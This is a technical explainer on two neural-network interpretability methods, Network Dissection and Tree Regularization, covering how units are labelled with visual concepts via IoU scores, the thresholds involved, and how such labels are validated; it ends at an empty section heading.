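# Network Dissection and Tree Regularization: explaining whole neural networks, and where the two methods stop working

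## Explaining a whole network instead of one prediction

Network Dissection and Tree Regularization are two methods from 2017 for explaining how a neural network behaves. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's test results, into a prediction by doing a very large number of simple calculations. A training procedure adjusts the numbers in those calculations, example after example, until the predictions are mostly right. The trained network can be accurate but still unreadable. For example, AlexNet, an image network from 2012, has 62 million such numbers, according to *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020).

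*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) labels individual units of an image network with everyday words such as "lamp" by comparing where in a picture each unit is active with where people have marked a lamp. Tree Regularization, which Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Beyond Sparsity*, changes the training so that a short series of yes-or-no questions can imitate the resulting network.

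### Units, layers and activation maps

Suppose a network receives an image of three pixels in a row, each either dark (0) or bright (1), and should output "yes" only when the middle pixel is bright and both its neighbours are dark. A single unit can do this. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds up the products. In many networks it then replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation. With weights of −1, 1 and −1, the activation for the image 0 1 0 is 1. For 1 1 0 it is −1 + 1, or 0, and for 1 0 1 the total is −2, which becomes 0. If the network outputs "yes" whenever the activation is above zero, it does so only for 0 1 0 out of the eight possible images.

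Larger networks consist of layers of units. The units in one layer compute their activations in parallel, and these activations are the inputs to the next layer.

A photograph has far more than three pixels, and a lamp can appear anywhere in it. Image networks therefore use convolutional units, which apply the same few weights at every position. Course slides from MIT give a very small example, in which the three weights above slide along the ten pixels 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0. The weights fit in eight positions and produce −1, 0, −1, 0, −2, 1, −1, 0. Setting the negatives to zero leaves the 1 as the only nonzero value. It is centered on the seventh pixel, the only bright one with dark pixels on both sides.

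Such a row of values is called an activation map. It contains all of one unit's outputs for one image, arranged by position. For a real picture, the map is a grid. In an example from the University of Minnesota's *Lecture 7 Convolutional Neural Networks*, a unit's weights cover 5 by 5 pixels in three colour channels, and the picture is 32 by 32 pixels. At each position, the unit multiplies each of 75 input values by its own weight, then adds the products and a constant to get one number. There are 28 positions across and 28 down, so the map has 28 by 28 values.

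The maps usually get coarser deeper in a network. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) lists the sizes for a network built like AlexNet. Its first convolutional layer has 96 units with 55 by 55 maps, and its fifth has 256 units with 13 by 13 maps. A 13 by 13 grid is rough, but it still separates a unit that becomes active over the lamp from one that becomes active over the bed, and Network Dissection depends on that separation. The layers after the convolutional ones have 4,096 units each and no grid, only one value per unit for the whole picture.

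### Decision trees

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, each about one input feature, and every path ends in a prediction. The three-pixel network can be copied exactly as a decision tree. The first question is whether the middle pixel is bright. If it is dark, the prediction is "no". If it is bright, the next question is whether the left pixel is also bright. If so, the prediction is "no". If not, the prediction is "no" when the right pixel is bright and "yes" when it is dark.

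The tree has three questions. Four of the eight images need only one question, two need two, and two need all three, so the tree's average path length, the mean number of questions per image, is 1.75. When a feature is a measurement instead of a bright or dark pixel, the question compares it with a threshold, for instance whether a patient's temperature is above 38 degrees.

### One prediction or all of them, after training or during it

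*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes the usual distinction between local and global explanations. A local explanation gives the reasons for one prediction, and a global explanation describes how the model behaves over all its inputs. "The bright middle pixel counted in favour" is a local explanation of the output for the image 0 1 0. The tree is a global explanation because it covers all eight images.

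For image networks, a common local explanation is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that would most affect the output if changed. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, raise the same worry about local explanations in general. Someone who has the reasons for one patient's prediction cannot tell whether they hold for the next, similar patient. A global explanation, such as a unit's label or a tree, is meant to hold for both. Local and global explanations differ only in degree, and Zhang and colleagues put a "semi-local" class between them, for explanations of a group of similar inputs. Global explanations also come from a finite set of examples and may not hold for inputs unlike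 those.

The methods also differ in timing: Network Dissection analyzes a trained network without changing it, while Tree Regularization intervenes during training. Lipton points out that explaining a model after training doesn't reduce its accuracy, since the model is unchanged. But *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, objects that such methods rely on approximations of a network instead of its own computation. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, would exempt dissection from this objection because it examines the network's own units and doesn't train a substitute model. Their reasoning holds for the activations but less well for the labels given to units, since Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define the aim of a label as a human-readable approximation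 of what makes the unit active.

The case for intervening in training is that ordinary training does not favor simple networks, and a short explanation of a complicated network has to leave much of it out. Many different settings of the weights can be about equally accurate, so Wu and colleagues look for one that is also simple. The resulting explanation describes the newly trained network, so a hospital that wants to understand a model it already runs learns little from it.

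### What do the parts respond to, and what would reproduce the outputs?

Network Dissection describes what each internal part of a network responds to, while Tree Regularization describes a procedure that would give the same outputs as the network. A good description of one kind doesn't necessarily include the other, as the three-pixel network shows.

A second network for the same task could have just two units. Unit A has an activation of 1 when the middle pixel is bright, and unit B adds up the two neighbours. The network outputs "yes" when A is larger than B. Its output matches the original network's for all eight images, so the same tree imitates both perfectly. Nobody could tell from the tree that only the original has a unit for "isolated bright pixel".

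Conversely, knowing what each unit detects is not enough to work out what the network will output. Suppose someone has correctly labelled the two units, A as "bright middle" and B as "bright neighbours". A network with these units could output "yes" when A exceeds B, when B exceeds A, or when either is above zero.

Bau and colleagues in effect ran the two-network comparison on a real network, an AlexNet trained to recognise places. At each position of the image, the activations of the 256 units in its fifth convolutional layer are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit. The researchers rotated this space at random, which turned every unit into a mixture of the old ones. The next layer can undo the rotation first, so the network's outputs stay exactly the same. But the number of distinct concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%. A tree that imitates the original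 network would imitate the rotated one equally well.

A unit's label doesn't show how much the network relies on that unit. In a 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues tested this separately by forcing units in another scene-recognition network to output zero. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without those four, out of 512 in the layer, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes dropped from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the top 20, it dropped to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. It is still unknown how the network weighs snow against houses, which a person would need to know to predict its output for a new photograph.

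Zhang and colleagues rank rules, including trees, above the meanings of hidden units in explanatory power, because rules are more explicit. That ranking suits a reader who wants to check a decision better than it suits an engineer, because a tree offers no unit to switch off. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that two models with the same input–output behaviour may compute it in radically different ways, one through robust features and the other through a brittle shortcut. If the models match only on the inputs tested so far, their outputs can differ on new ones, so the inside of a network can matter even to someone who cares only about outputs. The same survey reports that later studies found single units often respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated, in which case no single word is the right label.

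### Simulability

Tree Regularization is meant to meet a standard from Lipton, who calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. Later papers often call this property simulability. Even small networks fail this test. Wu and colleagues demonstrate their method on a network that takes two numbers as input and has layers of 100, 100 and 10 units, which requires more than 11,000 weights.

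Decision trees are not automatically interpretable. Lipton distinguishes the total size of a model from the work needed for one prediction, and in a tree the two can differ greatly. A full tree ten questions deep contains 1,023 questions, but any single prediction uses only ten. He concludes that a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact network. Wu and colleagues measure the work per prediction, so they focus on average path length. Zhang and colleagues use a less demanding standard. They consider a deep tree over meaningful features interpretable even if nobody could work through it mentally, much as the source code of Linux is.

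More recent work often uses "simulatability" to mean a score for how well an explanation helps someone predict a model's outputs. Language models now frequently make these predictions in place of people, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that they can do well without the explanation. Given only a task description and the names of the possible answers, they scored above 0.7 on several datasets where always giving the task's correct answer would score 0.5. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the explanation helped.

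In Tree Regularization, the person steps through the tree instead of the network. What they learn about the network therefore depends on fidelity, the share of examples on which the tree and the network give the same prediction.

### The forerunners

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) already used fidelity as a central measure. Its program, TREPAN, grew a tree from the outputs of a trained network. In ordinary tree-growing, few training examples are left for choosing the questions near the bottom of the tree. TREPAN generated artificial inputs and ran the network on them, so that it had at least 1,000 cases for choosing each question. Its questions could be compound, for example whether at least two of three conditions hold.

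Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks with 13 to 64 input features, and capped the trees at 15 questions. Fidelity, the share of cases where tree and network agree, ranged from 85.7% on a DNA task to 95.9% on votes in the US Congress. For heart disease, the extracted tree was right in 81.8% of cases, compared with 84.5% for the network and 71.0% for a conventional tree grown directly from the data. The networks were small, with a single layer of at most 40 hidden units. TREPAN used only the networks' answers, and its inventors remark that it would also work on a nearest-neighbour classifier, a model that predicts by looking up similar past cases and has no units to describe. Wu and colleagues used the tree during training to make the network itself easier to copy.

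People first labelled units by hand. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, without labels for the objects in them. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most and showed paid online workers the regions responsible. The workers named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit, and sorted the theme into one of six groups, from simple colours to whole scenes. In each layer, around 60% of the units had a theme that fitted at least three quarters of their images.

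Object detectors had formed although the network had not been trained to detect objects. Among the 256 units of the last layer that still had a grid, 15 detected buildings, nine detected people, and six detected lamps, each a different type. The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared (0.54). Another 115 units detected no object, and Zhou and colleagues could not say whether those were badly trained or stood for textures and parts. The method was slow because people had to look through 60 pictures for every unit and start again with every new network. Network Dissection replaced this inspection with an automatic comparison, for which people label the pixels of one collection of images in advance.

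## How to match a network's units to visual concepts

Network Dissection scores each unit by how well it outlines one kind of thing in a picture. It requires a trained network and a probe dataset, a set of labelled images for finding out what the units respond to. Bau and colleagues assembled one called Broden, with labels for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. The network processes each image only once, so the analysis takes little computation. Dai, Cai and colleagues (2021) report in *UniMoCo* that analysing ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, takes no more than an hour and a half on one graphics processor.

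### From activation maps to masks

The first step is to run every probe image through the network and record the activation maps of one layer. The probe dataset, Broden, has 63,305 images, according to Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) in *From Colors to Classes*. Each map in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer has 13 by 13 positions, so one unit produces about 10.7 million activations across the dataset.

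The second step is to find, for each unit, the threshold that its activations exceed at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. For a unit in AlexNet's fifth layer, about 53,000 activations exceed the threshold. Each unit needs its own threshold because units have different scales, so an activation of 5 may be ordinary for one unit and very rare for another.

A unit exceeds its threshold at 0.5% of positions, which on a 13 by 13 grid averages 0.85 positions per image. If it exceeds the threshold in a three by three block over a lamp, those nine positions equal the average total for ten or eleven images. A unit with a few strong responses is therefore below its threshold everywhere in most images.

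The third step is to enlarge each activation map to the resolution of the labels. Bau and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which sets each pixel to a weighted average of the four nearest grid values, with more weight on the nearer ones. They place each grid value at the centre of the patch of the picture that can influence it. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer version of the original paper, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) warn that a unit may respond mainly to something off-centre in that patch, which makes the enlarged map wrong by a few pixels.

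The fourth step is to turn the enlarged map into a mask of every pixel whose value reaches the unit's threshold. The workshop paper *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, defines the 0.5% as a share of the pixels after enlargement rather than of the grid positions before enlargement. The two definitions can give slightly different masks, because interpolation changes the share of the map above a given value.

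### Scoring a mask against every concept

The score of a unit k for a concept c is the intersection over union (IoU) of the unit's masks and the concept's labels, with the pixels added up over the images x:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(k, x) ∩ L(c, x)| / Σ |M(k, x) ∪ L(c, x)|

M(k, x) is unit k's mask for image x, L(c, x) is the set of pixels in that image labelled with concept c, and the vertical bars stand for the number of pixels in a region. The upper sum counts the pixels in both regions, and the lower sum counts those in at least one.

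Suppose a unit's masks cover 4,000 pixels in total, the label "lamp" covers 6,000, and 1,000 pixels belong to both. Adding the two areas counts the overlap twice, so the union is 4,000 + 6,000 − 1,000 = 9,000 pixels. The IoU is 1,000/9,000, or about 0.11.

The formula adds up the overlaps and the unions across all images before dividing, which affects the score. Suppose mask and label coincide exactly on 100 pixels in one image, while in a second image they cover 9,900 pixels between them without overlapping. Averaging the two images' scores would give 0.5, but the formula gives 100/10,000, or 0.01. A unit therefore scores badly if it matches the concept perfectly in one image but mismatches it over a large area in another, or if it is active in many images without the concept.

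Both sums include only images with at least one label from the concept's own category, such as "object" or "texture". Broden merges several collections that people labelled for different purposes, so a photograph from the texture collection may contain a lamp that nobody marked. Without this rule, a lamp unit would get a lower score for responding to that lamp.

Scoring each of the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer against 1,197 concepts produces 306,432 scores. Network Dissection labels a unit with its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04, and counts the unit as a concept detector. Finally, it counts the distinct concepts among the layer's labels, which Bau and colleagues call the number of unique detectors. Six units labeled "lamp" add six to the number of detectors but only one to the number of unique detectors.

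Keeping a single label per unit loses information. One unit in GoogLeNet, a 2014 image network, responds to both horses and dogs, but Bau and colleagues present it as a dog detector with an IoU of 0.152. Dai and colleagues suspect that the single-label rule distorts the count of distinct concepts. A concept that is easy to outline can become the label of a unit that also detects something else, and the second concept then goes uncounted.

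### What the two thresholds rule out

An IoU of 0.04 looks like a very poor match, and even the best examples on Bau and colleagues' project page are far from 1. ResNet, the deepest network in the original comparison, has a train detector with an IoU of 0.293 and a dog detector with 0.216. The best house detector in VGG, another common image network, reaches 0.070.

Some of this is due to size. The IoU is highest when the smaller region lies entirely inside the larger one, and it then equals the smaller area divided by the larger. If the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, a concept that covers more than 12.5% can never reach the threshold of 0.04, because 0.5/12.5 is 0.04. Neither can a concept that covers less than 0.02%, because 0.02/0.5 is also 0.04.

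Between these limits, the threshold is much stricter for some concepts than for others. The last column below gives the share of the mask that must lie on the concept for the IoU to reach 0.04.

| Concept's share of the pixels | Highest possible IoU | Share of the mask needed on the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 | cannot reach 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 4.6% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 7.7% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 11.5% |
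| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.025 | cannot reach 0.04 |

For a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels, only 7.7% of the mask has to lie on the concept, though this is still well above the 0.5% expected from a mask placed at random. For a concept that covers 10% of the pixels, four fifths of the mask must lie on it.

Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so a colour covers 9.1% of the pixels on average. A unit's mask can reach an IoU of at most 0.055 with a colour of that size, and about 74% of the mask has to lie on the colour for the unit to get it as a label. If a colour covers more than an eighth of the pixels, no unit can get it as a label, even one that responds to nothing else.

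A unit with a low IoU can still be good at detecting whether a picture contains an object, even if it outlines the object poorly. In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues describe a scene-recognition network with a unit whose IoU with airplanes is only 0.09. They used the unit's highest activation in each picture to separate airplanes from other objects in ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by the object they show. This classified the pictures correctly 85.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

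These limits are 0.04 times and 25 times the area of the mask, which is assumed to cover 0.5% of the pixels in the images that enter the score. The threshold guarantees this coverage only for Broden as a whole, and only approximately because of the enlargement. The assumption is safe for colours because practically every image has colour labels, but texture labels exist for only about 6,600 images, roughly a tenth of the collection. If a unit were active only in those images, its masks would cover nearly 5% of their area, so the upper limit would exceed 100% and have no effect. If another unit's masks covered just 0.05% of the texture images, the upper limit would drop to 1.25%. The 47 textures each cover about 2% of these images on average, so that unit could not get a typical texture label.

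In the longer paper, Zhou and colleagues varied the activation threshold, trying shares from 0.25% to 4%. With a looser threshold, more units received general labels such as colours and textures. One unit selective for paintings and another for horses both became detectors of "brown". The size limits also help to explain this, because at 4% the upper limit rises to 100% and even the most common colours can pass. With a threshold tighter than 0.5%, they found fewer objects. They chose 0.5% because it brought out the specific concepts.

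The 0.04 cut-off for the IoU is a convention. Bau and colleagues report that other values changed how many units counted as detectors but not how the networks ranked. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) still uses the cut-off, applying it to learned combinations of units, called directions, in ResNet18. There, 407 directions qualified as detectors, covering 269 distinct concepts, only one of which was a colour.

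### From colours to objects

Bau and colleagues first compared the five convolutional layers of AlexNet. Units in the first two mostly matched colours and textures, while most object and part detectors were in the fifth. In the version trained to recognise scenes, first-layer labels included "orange" and "red", and second-layer labels included "lacelike" and "lined". The fifth layer had units for beds, cars and mountains. A version trained on ImageNet had fifth-layer units for wheels, cats and legs.

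In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues found a similar order in VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers. They changed the activation threshold to the top 1% and used a second network instead of human labels to mark the concepts. Units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part. Two layers earlier, units matched 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part, the most parts in any layer.

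This may be because early units in a convolutional network receive only a small part of the picture, too small to contain a bed. Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, allow a test of this explanation. They divide a picture into patches, and from the first layer on, they can use information from all the patches when processing each one. Dorszewski and colleagues labelled units in four vision transformers with CLIP-Dissect, a method that does not need labelled pixels.

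The order was the same, with colours the largest category in the first layer and almost absent from the last, where objects, animals and plants were common. The number of different labels per layer started below 100 and roughly doubled. Early layers had many duplicates, and in one network 19 first-layer units had the label "green". The limited view of early convolutional units therefore cannot be the whole explanation. However, the study kept only the units whose labels fitted better than the average for their layer, so we cannot tell from it whether clear labels are more common in late layers than in early ones.

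### Architectures and training images

Bau and colleagues then compared the last convolutional layers of different networks. ResNet had the most distinct concepts, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The longer paper ranks DenseNet, another deep network, between ResNet and VGG. Networks trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, had more distinct concepts than networks trained on ImageNet.

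The ranking has at least one apparent exception, the VGG network trained on ImageNet. It comes after all three GoogLeNets in the original paper's chart, which seems to run from the highest count to the lowest.

Bau and colleagues suggest that deeper networks allow more interpretable units, but their ranking of networks by interpretability only partly fits this. ResNet, with 152 layers, ranked first, although the DenseNet they tested has 161. GoogLeNet has 22 layers and ranked below VGG-16, which has 16.

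The networks also differ in width. The workshop paper gives counts for object detectors alone, and these counts are shown here with each layer's size.

| Network and training images | Units in the layer | Units that detect an object | Distinct objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet, Places | 256 | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet, Places | 2,048 | 774 | 84 |

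ResNet has eight times as many units as AlexNet, but when both are trained on scenes, its units match only about twice as many distinct objects. That is roughly one distinct object for every 24 units, compared with one for every six in AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the longer paper that counting distinct concepts may favour large networks. When they divided the count by the number of units, VGG came first. They kept the plain count as their main measure because it reflects the variety of concepts in a layer. The plain count is reasonable for describing one network, but the ranking based on it is poor evidence that one design produces clearer units than another.

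The advantage of scene training also depends on whether one counts detectors or distinct objects. Bau and colleagues attribute the advantage to scenes containing several objects, so that detecting the objects helps to recognise the scene. Compared with training on ImageNet, scene training led both AlexNet and ResNet to detect more distinct objects, but the number of object detectors rose in AlexNet and fell in ResNet. Training on ImageNet had produced many units that detected the same things, most often dogs.

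### Training without labels

Scene and object training both rely on people to label the photographs. In self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the data. For example, a network can learn to colour grey photographs, reassemble a picture from shuffled pieces or predict the sound that goes with a video frame. Bau and colleagues dissected ten AlexNets trained on such tasks. They found many texture detectors but few object detectors, and no task came close to training with labels.

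The detectors that did form often suited the task. The network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, since it had never received colour as input. The network trained on sound had units for cars and heads, both likely sources of sound. Bau and colleagues propose that units come to represent whatever the task requires.

The shortage of detectors came from the training methods of the time. Dai and colleagues used a newer method, contrastive training, in which a network learns to match two altered copies of the same photograph. A ResNet-50 trained this way on ImageNet without labels had more detectors in its last convolutional layer than one trained conventionally with labels. Adding labels to the contrastive training increased the number of detectors further. The number of distinct concepts followed no clear trend and was highest when only 10% of the images had labels.

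Networks that generate pictures can also develop such units without labels. In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues dissected a network that generated images of kitchens. One of its middle layers contained 19 units for whole objects and 41 for object parts.

Training with labels also did better in a more recent comparison. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tests how well single units in two vision transformers pick out pictures of twelve broad classes, such as primates and vehicles. It scores each unit by AUC, which measures how well the unit ranks pictures of a class above other pictures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For primates, 107 units scored above 0.70 in the network trained with labels, compared with 30 in the self-supervised network, DINOv2. The labelled network had more such units for eleven of the twelve classes, and neither network had any for food. These scores are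 for whole pictures, so they are not directly comparable with IoU. The classes also come from ImageNet, whose categories the labelled network had been trained to tell apart.

By contrast, Dorszewski and colleagues found that the concept labels of units in DINOv2, which is self-supervised, fitted slightly better on average than those of the other three transformers. The 2017 result therefore does not hold for self-supervision in general, and whether training labels help depends on the training method and the measure.

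### Training conditions and layer width

Bau and colleagues also varied how they trained an AlexNet for scenes. Starting from different random weights made little difference to the number of detectors. Leaving out dropout, which switches off random units during training, led to more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training to a common average and spread, had the largest effect. It greatly reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the rescaling makes it easier for training to mix the units' roles, much as their random rotation did. ResNet uses batch normalization throughout and still ranked first, so the technique does not always prevent detectors from forming.

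Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through the 2.4 million photographs. The fifth layer as a whole did not move from textures to objects during training, but individual units did change what they detected. Zhou and colleagues followed one unit that switched from detecting roads to detecting cars, and another that switched from roads to airplanes.

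When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, 117 of the 256 fifth-layer units changed concept and 139 kept theirs. One unit that had detected white dogs now detected waterfalls. For most of the changed units, the new concept looked like the old one in some way, such as shape (47 units), texture (31) or colour (18). A list of unit labels is therefore valid for only one set of weights, and anyone who retrains the network has to repeat the dissection.

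Bau and colleagues also widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and trained the network on scenes. The wider layer had many more detectors and more distinct concepts, while accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point. The extra width may not account for the whole gain, because they also replaced the large layers after it with a simple average. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 units, added few new concepts. They suggest that AlexNet may be able to separate only so many concepts, or that only so many are useful for recognising scenes.

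Networks with more distinct object detectors tended to be more accurate when Bau and colleagues reused each network's last convolutional layer for another task, recognising human actions such as gardening or fishing. But the networks formed two clusters, one trained with labels and one without, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between these groups. The most accurate network was the ResNet trained on ImageNet, which had fewer distinct object detectors than the ResNet trained on scenes.

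## Checking whether a unit's label is right

The concept that best matches a unit can still be the wrong label. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) give an example of the harm this could do. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, and a unit that seems to detect cloudy areas in the lungs actually detects markings that one hospital adds to its images. A doctor who believes the label would have a false reason to trust the diagnosis.

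### What human raters accepted

Bau and colleagues compared their labels with people's descriptions of units in the AlexNet trained on scenes. Workers in the 2014 study of object detectors had already written short phrases for each unit. Raters judged whether each phrase was valid, and units with a valid phrase counted as interpretable. For these units only, raters then looked at 15 pictures with the unit's most active regions highlighted, and answered yes or no to whether a given phrase described most of them. The phrases from people and from Network Dissection appeared in random order, and the raters did not know which was which.

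The last column below is the share of accepted Network Dissection labels multiplied by the number of interpretable units, divided by the size of the layer.

| Convolutional layer | Interpretable units | Human phrases accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted | Accepted labels as a share of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% | 22% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% | 28% |
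| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% | 35% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% | 40% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% | 54% |

In the fifth layer, raters judged the method's labels for 194 of the 256 units. They accepted 71% of these labels, compared with 91% of the human phrases, so about 138 units, or 54% of the layer, had a confirmed label. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the 57 labels they judged, which confirmed labels for about 21 of the 96 units, or 22%. Some of the unrated labels may also be right.

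The results also depend on the type of concept. In the longer paper, Zhou and colleagues report that raters accepted 75% of the object labels in the fifth layer and 86% of the scene labels, slightly more than the 81% for human scene phrases. They accepted only 39% of the texture labels, compared with 96% of the human texture phrases. Some disagreements are about which description to choose. For example, people described one fourth-layer unit as "horizontal lines", while Network Dissection labelled it "crosswalk".

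### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Raters who see only the pictures that activate a unit most can't tell when other pictures show the same concept but don't activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active for the dogs and the cat but not for the other animals, so the right label is "pet".

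| Label | Recall: share of activating pictures that fit the label | Precision: share of pictures fitting the label that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall and precision have these meanings here because the label is used to predict the unit's activity. Papers that treat the unit as a detector of the concept swap the two meanings.

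Suppose a unit detects pets. Showing raters the pictures that activate it most measures only recall, so the label "animal" would get a perfect rating even though it is too broad. Precision doesn't penalize labels that are too narrow, so "dog" and "cat" would score as well as "pet". Of the three measures, only intersection over union (IoU) would give "pet" the highest score.

The researchers turned this example into two sanity checks for any score. The missing labels test starts with the right concept for a unit and deletes half of its labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test adds labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, which makes the concept too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests. If the concept starts as a perfect match, IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 in each test, but precision stays at 1 in the missing labels test and recall stays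 at 1 in the extra labels test.

They ran the tests on 18 scores, using units from image and language networks, and counted how often each score fell noticeably. A score passed only if it fell for more than 90% of the units in every test. The table gives the results on real units for six of the scores. Its last column comes from a separate experiment on units with a known concept, such as output units trained to recognise one class. It measures how consistently a score ranks right labels above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives nearly 0.

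| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when there were extra labels | Ranking of right labels above wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

IoU, correlation and three other scores passed. Most failures involved rare concepts. If a concept appears in one picture in 1,000, doubling its labels changes the accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, because nearly all pictures still neither contain the concept nor strongly activate the unit.

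Correlation did better than IoU on units with known concepts, probably because IoU reduces every activation to "active" or "inactive". Passing the tests is only a minimum requirement. The tests on image networks used labels for whole pictures, so they support the IoU formula but not Network Dissection's pixel masks or its 0.04 cut-off.

Measuring correlation with human raters is expensive because they have to look at ordinary pictures as well as the ones that activate the unit most. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) that three ratings for every picture would cost about $600 per label. Raters also got about 13% of their answers wrong. At that error rate, if a concept appears in 50 out of 50,000 pictures, raters would report it correctly in about 44 pictures and wrongly in about 6,500.

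The researchers reduced the cost to $0.72 per label by using 90 pictures and two raters per picture. They chose mostly pictures that strongly activated the unit and that an image-and-text model predicted would show the concept, then corrected the estimate for this selection. They also used the model's predictions to give less weight to unlikely answers. The best of the five labelling methods they tested reached an average correlation of 0.19.

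*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) left Network Dissection out of its human study because the method had done poorly in an automatic comparison. The method's labels had an average correlation of 0.12 with the units of a ResNet-50 and 0.03 with those of a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that Broden lacks the animal species needed for such networks. The method is also not designed for units without an activation map, like those in the transformer. On a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the average correlation was 0.20.

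### Generated and edited pictures

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes methods that check a label by generating new images of the proposed concept and testing whether they activate the unit. This can show that a label is too broad. If a unit labeled "animal" detects only pets, many images generated from that word will not activate it.

The check is much worse at catching labels that are too narrow. Every picture generated from the word "dog" would activate the pet unit, so the wrong label would pass. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) warns that a high average activation on generated pictures doesn't show that the unit is specific, since it may respond strongly to many other prompts. The paper therefore also reports how well the unit separates generated pictures from random ones, and the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The separation score would also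 miss the mistake in "dog", because most random pictures contain no pets. The correlation can reveal it if the test pictures include cats.

*LINE* (2026) does the reverse and removes the concept from an existing photograph. In two of its examples from a ResNet-50, removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the unit with that label to nearly zero. This is good evidence that the units were not responding to the sky or the railway track around the object, but the same units might still respond to something else in another photograph.

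### Chance in the choice of pictures

A label may also depend on which pictures are in the probe dataset. Yan and colleagues test this by drawing pictures at random from the dataset, with repeats allowed, until they have a new dataset of the same size. They do this 100 times, label the unit each time, and collect the labels, starting with the most frequent, until these account for at least 95 of the runs. If this leaves only one label, it is stable, while several labels mean that the data are not enough to choose between them. On a ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect, possibly because Network Dissection uses the location of the activations.

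They also derive a limit on the error in a measured IoU. For one unit and one concept, the measured value lies within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the true one with probability 1 − δ, where n is the number of independent examples in the union. For 1,000 examples and a probability of 95%, the limit is 0.043, which is larger than the 0.04 cut-off itself. The actual error is usually smaller than this worst case. But neighbouring pixels are not independent, so n is closer to the number of pictures than to the number of pixels, and the average object in Broden appears in only 491 pictures. For a unit that barely passes the cut-off, resampling is therefore more informative than the formula.

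Resampling cannot detect a fault that all the pictures share. Suppose the X-rays are labelled only as whole images, and every X-ray with cloudy lungs also has the hospital's markings. The unit would then get the same wrong label in all 100 runs.

### Units with several meanings

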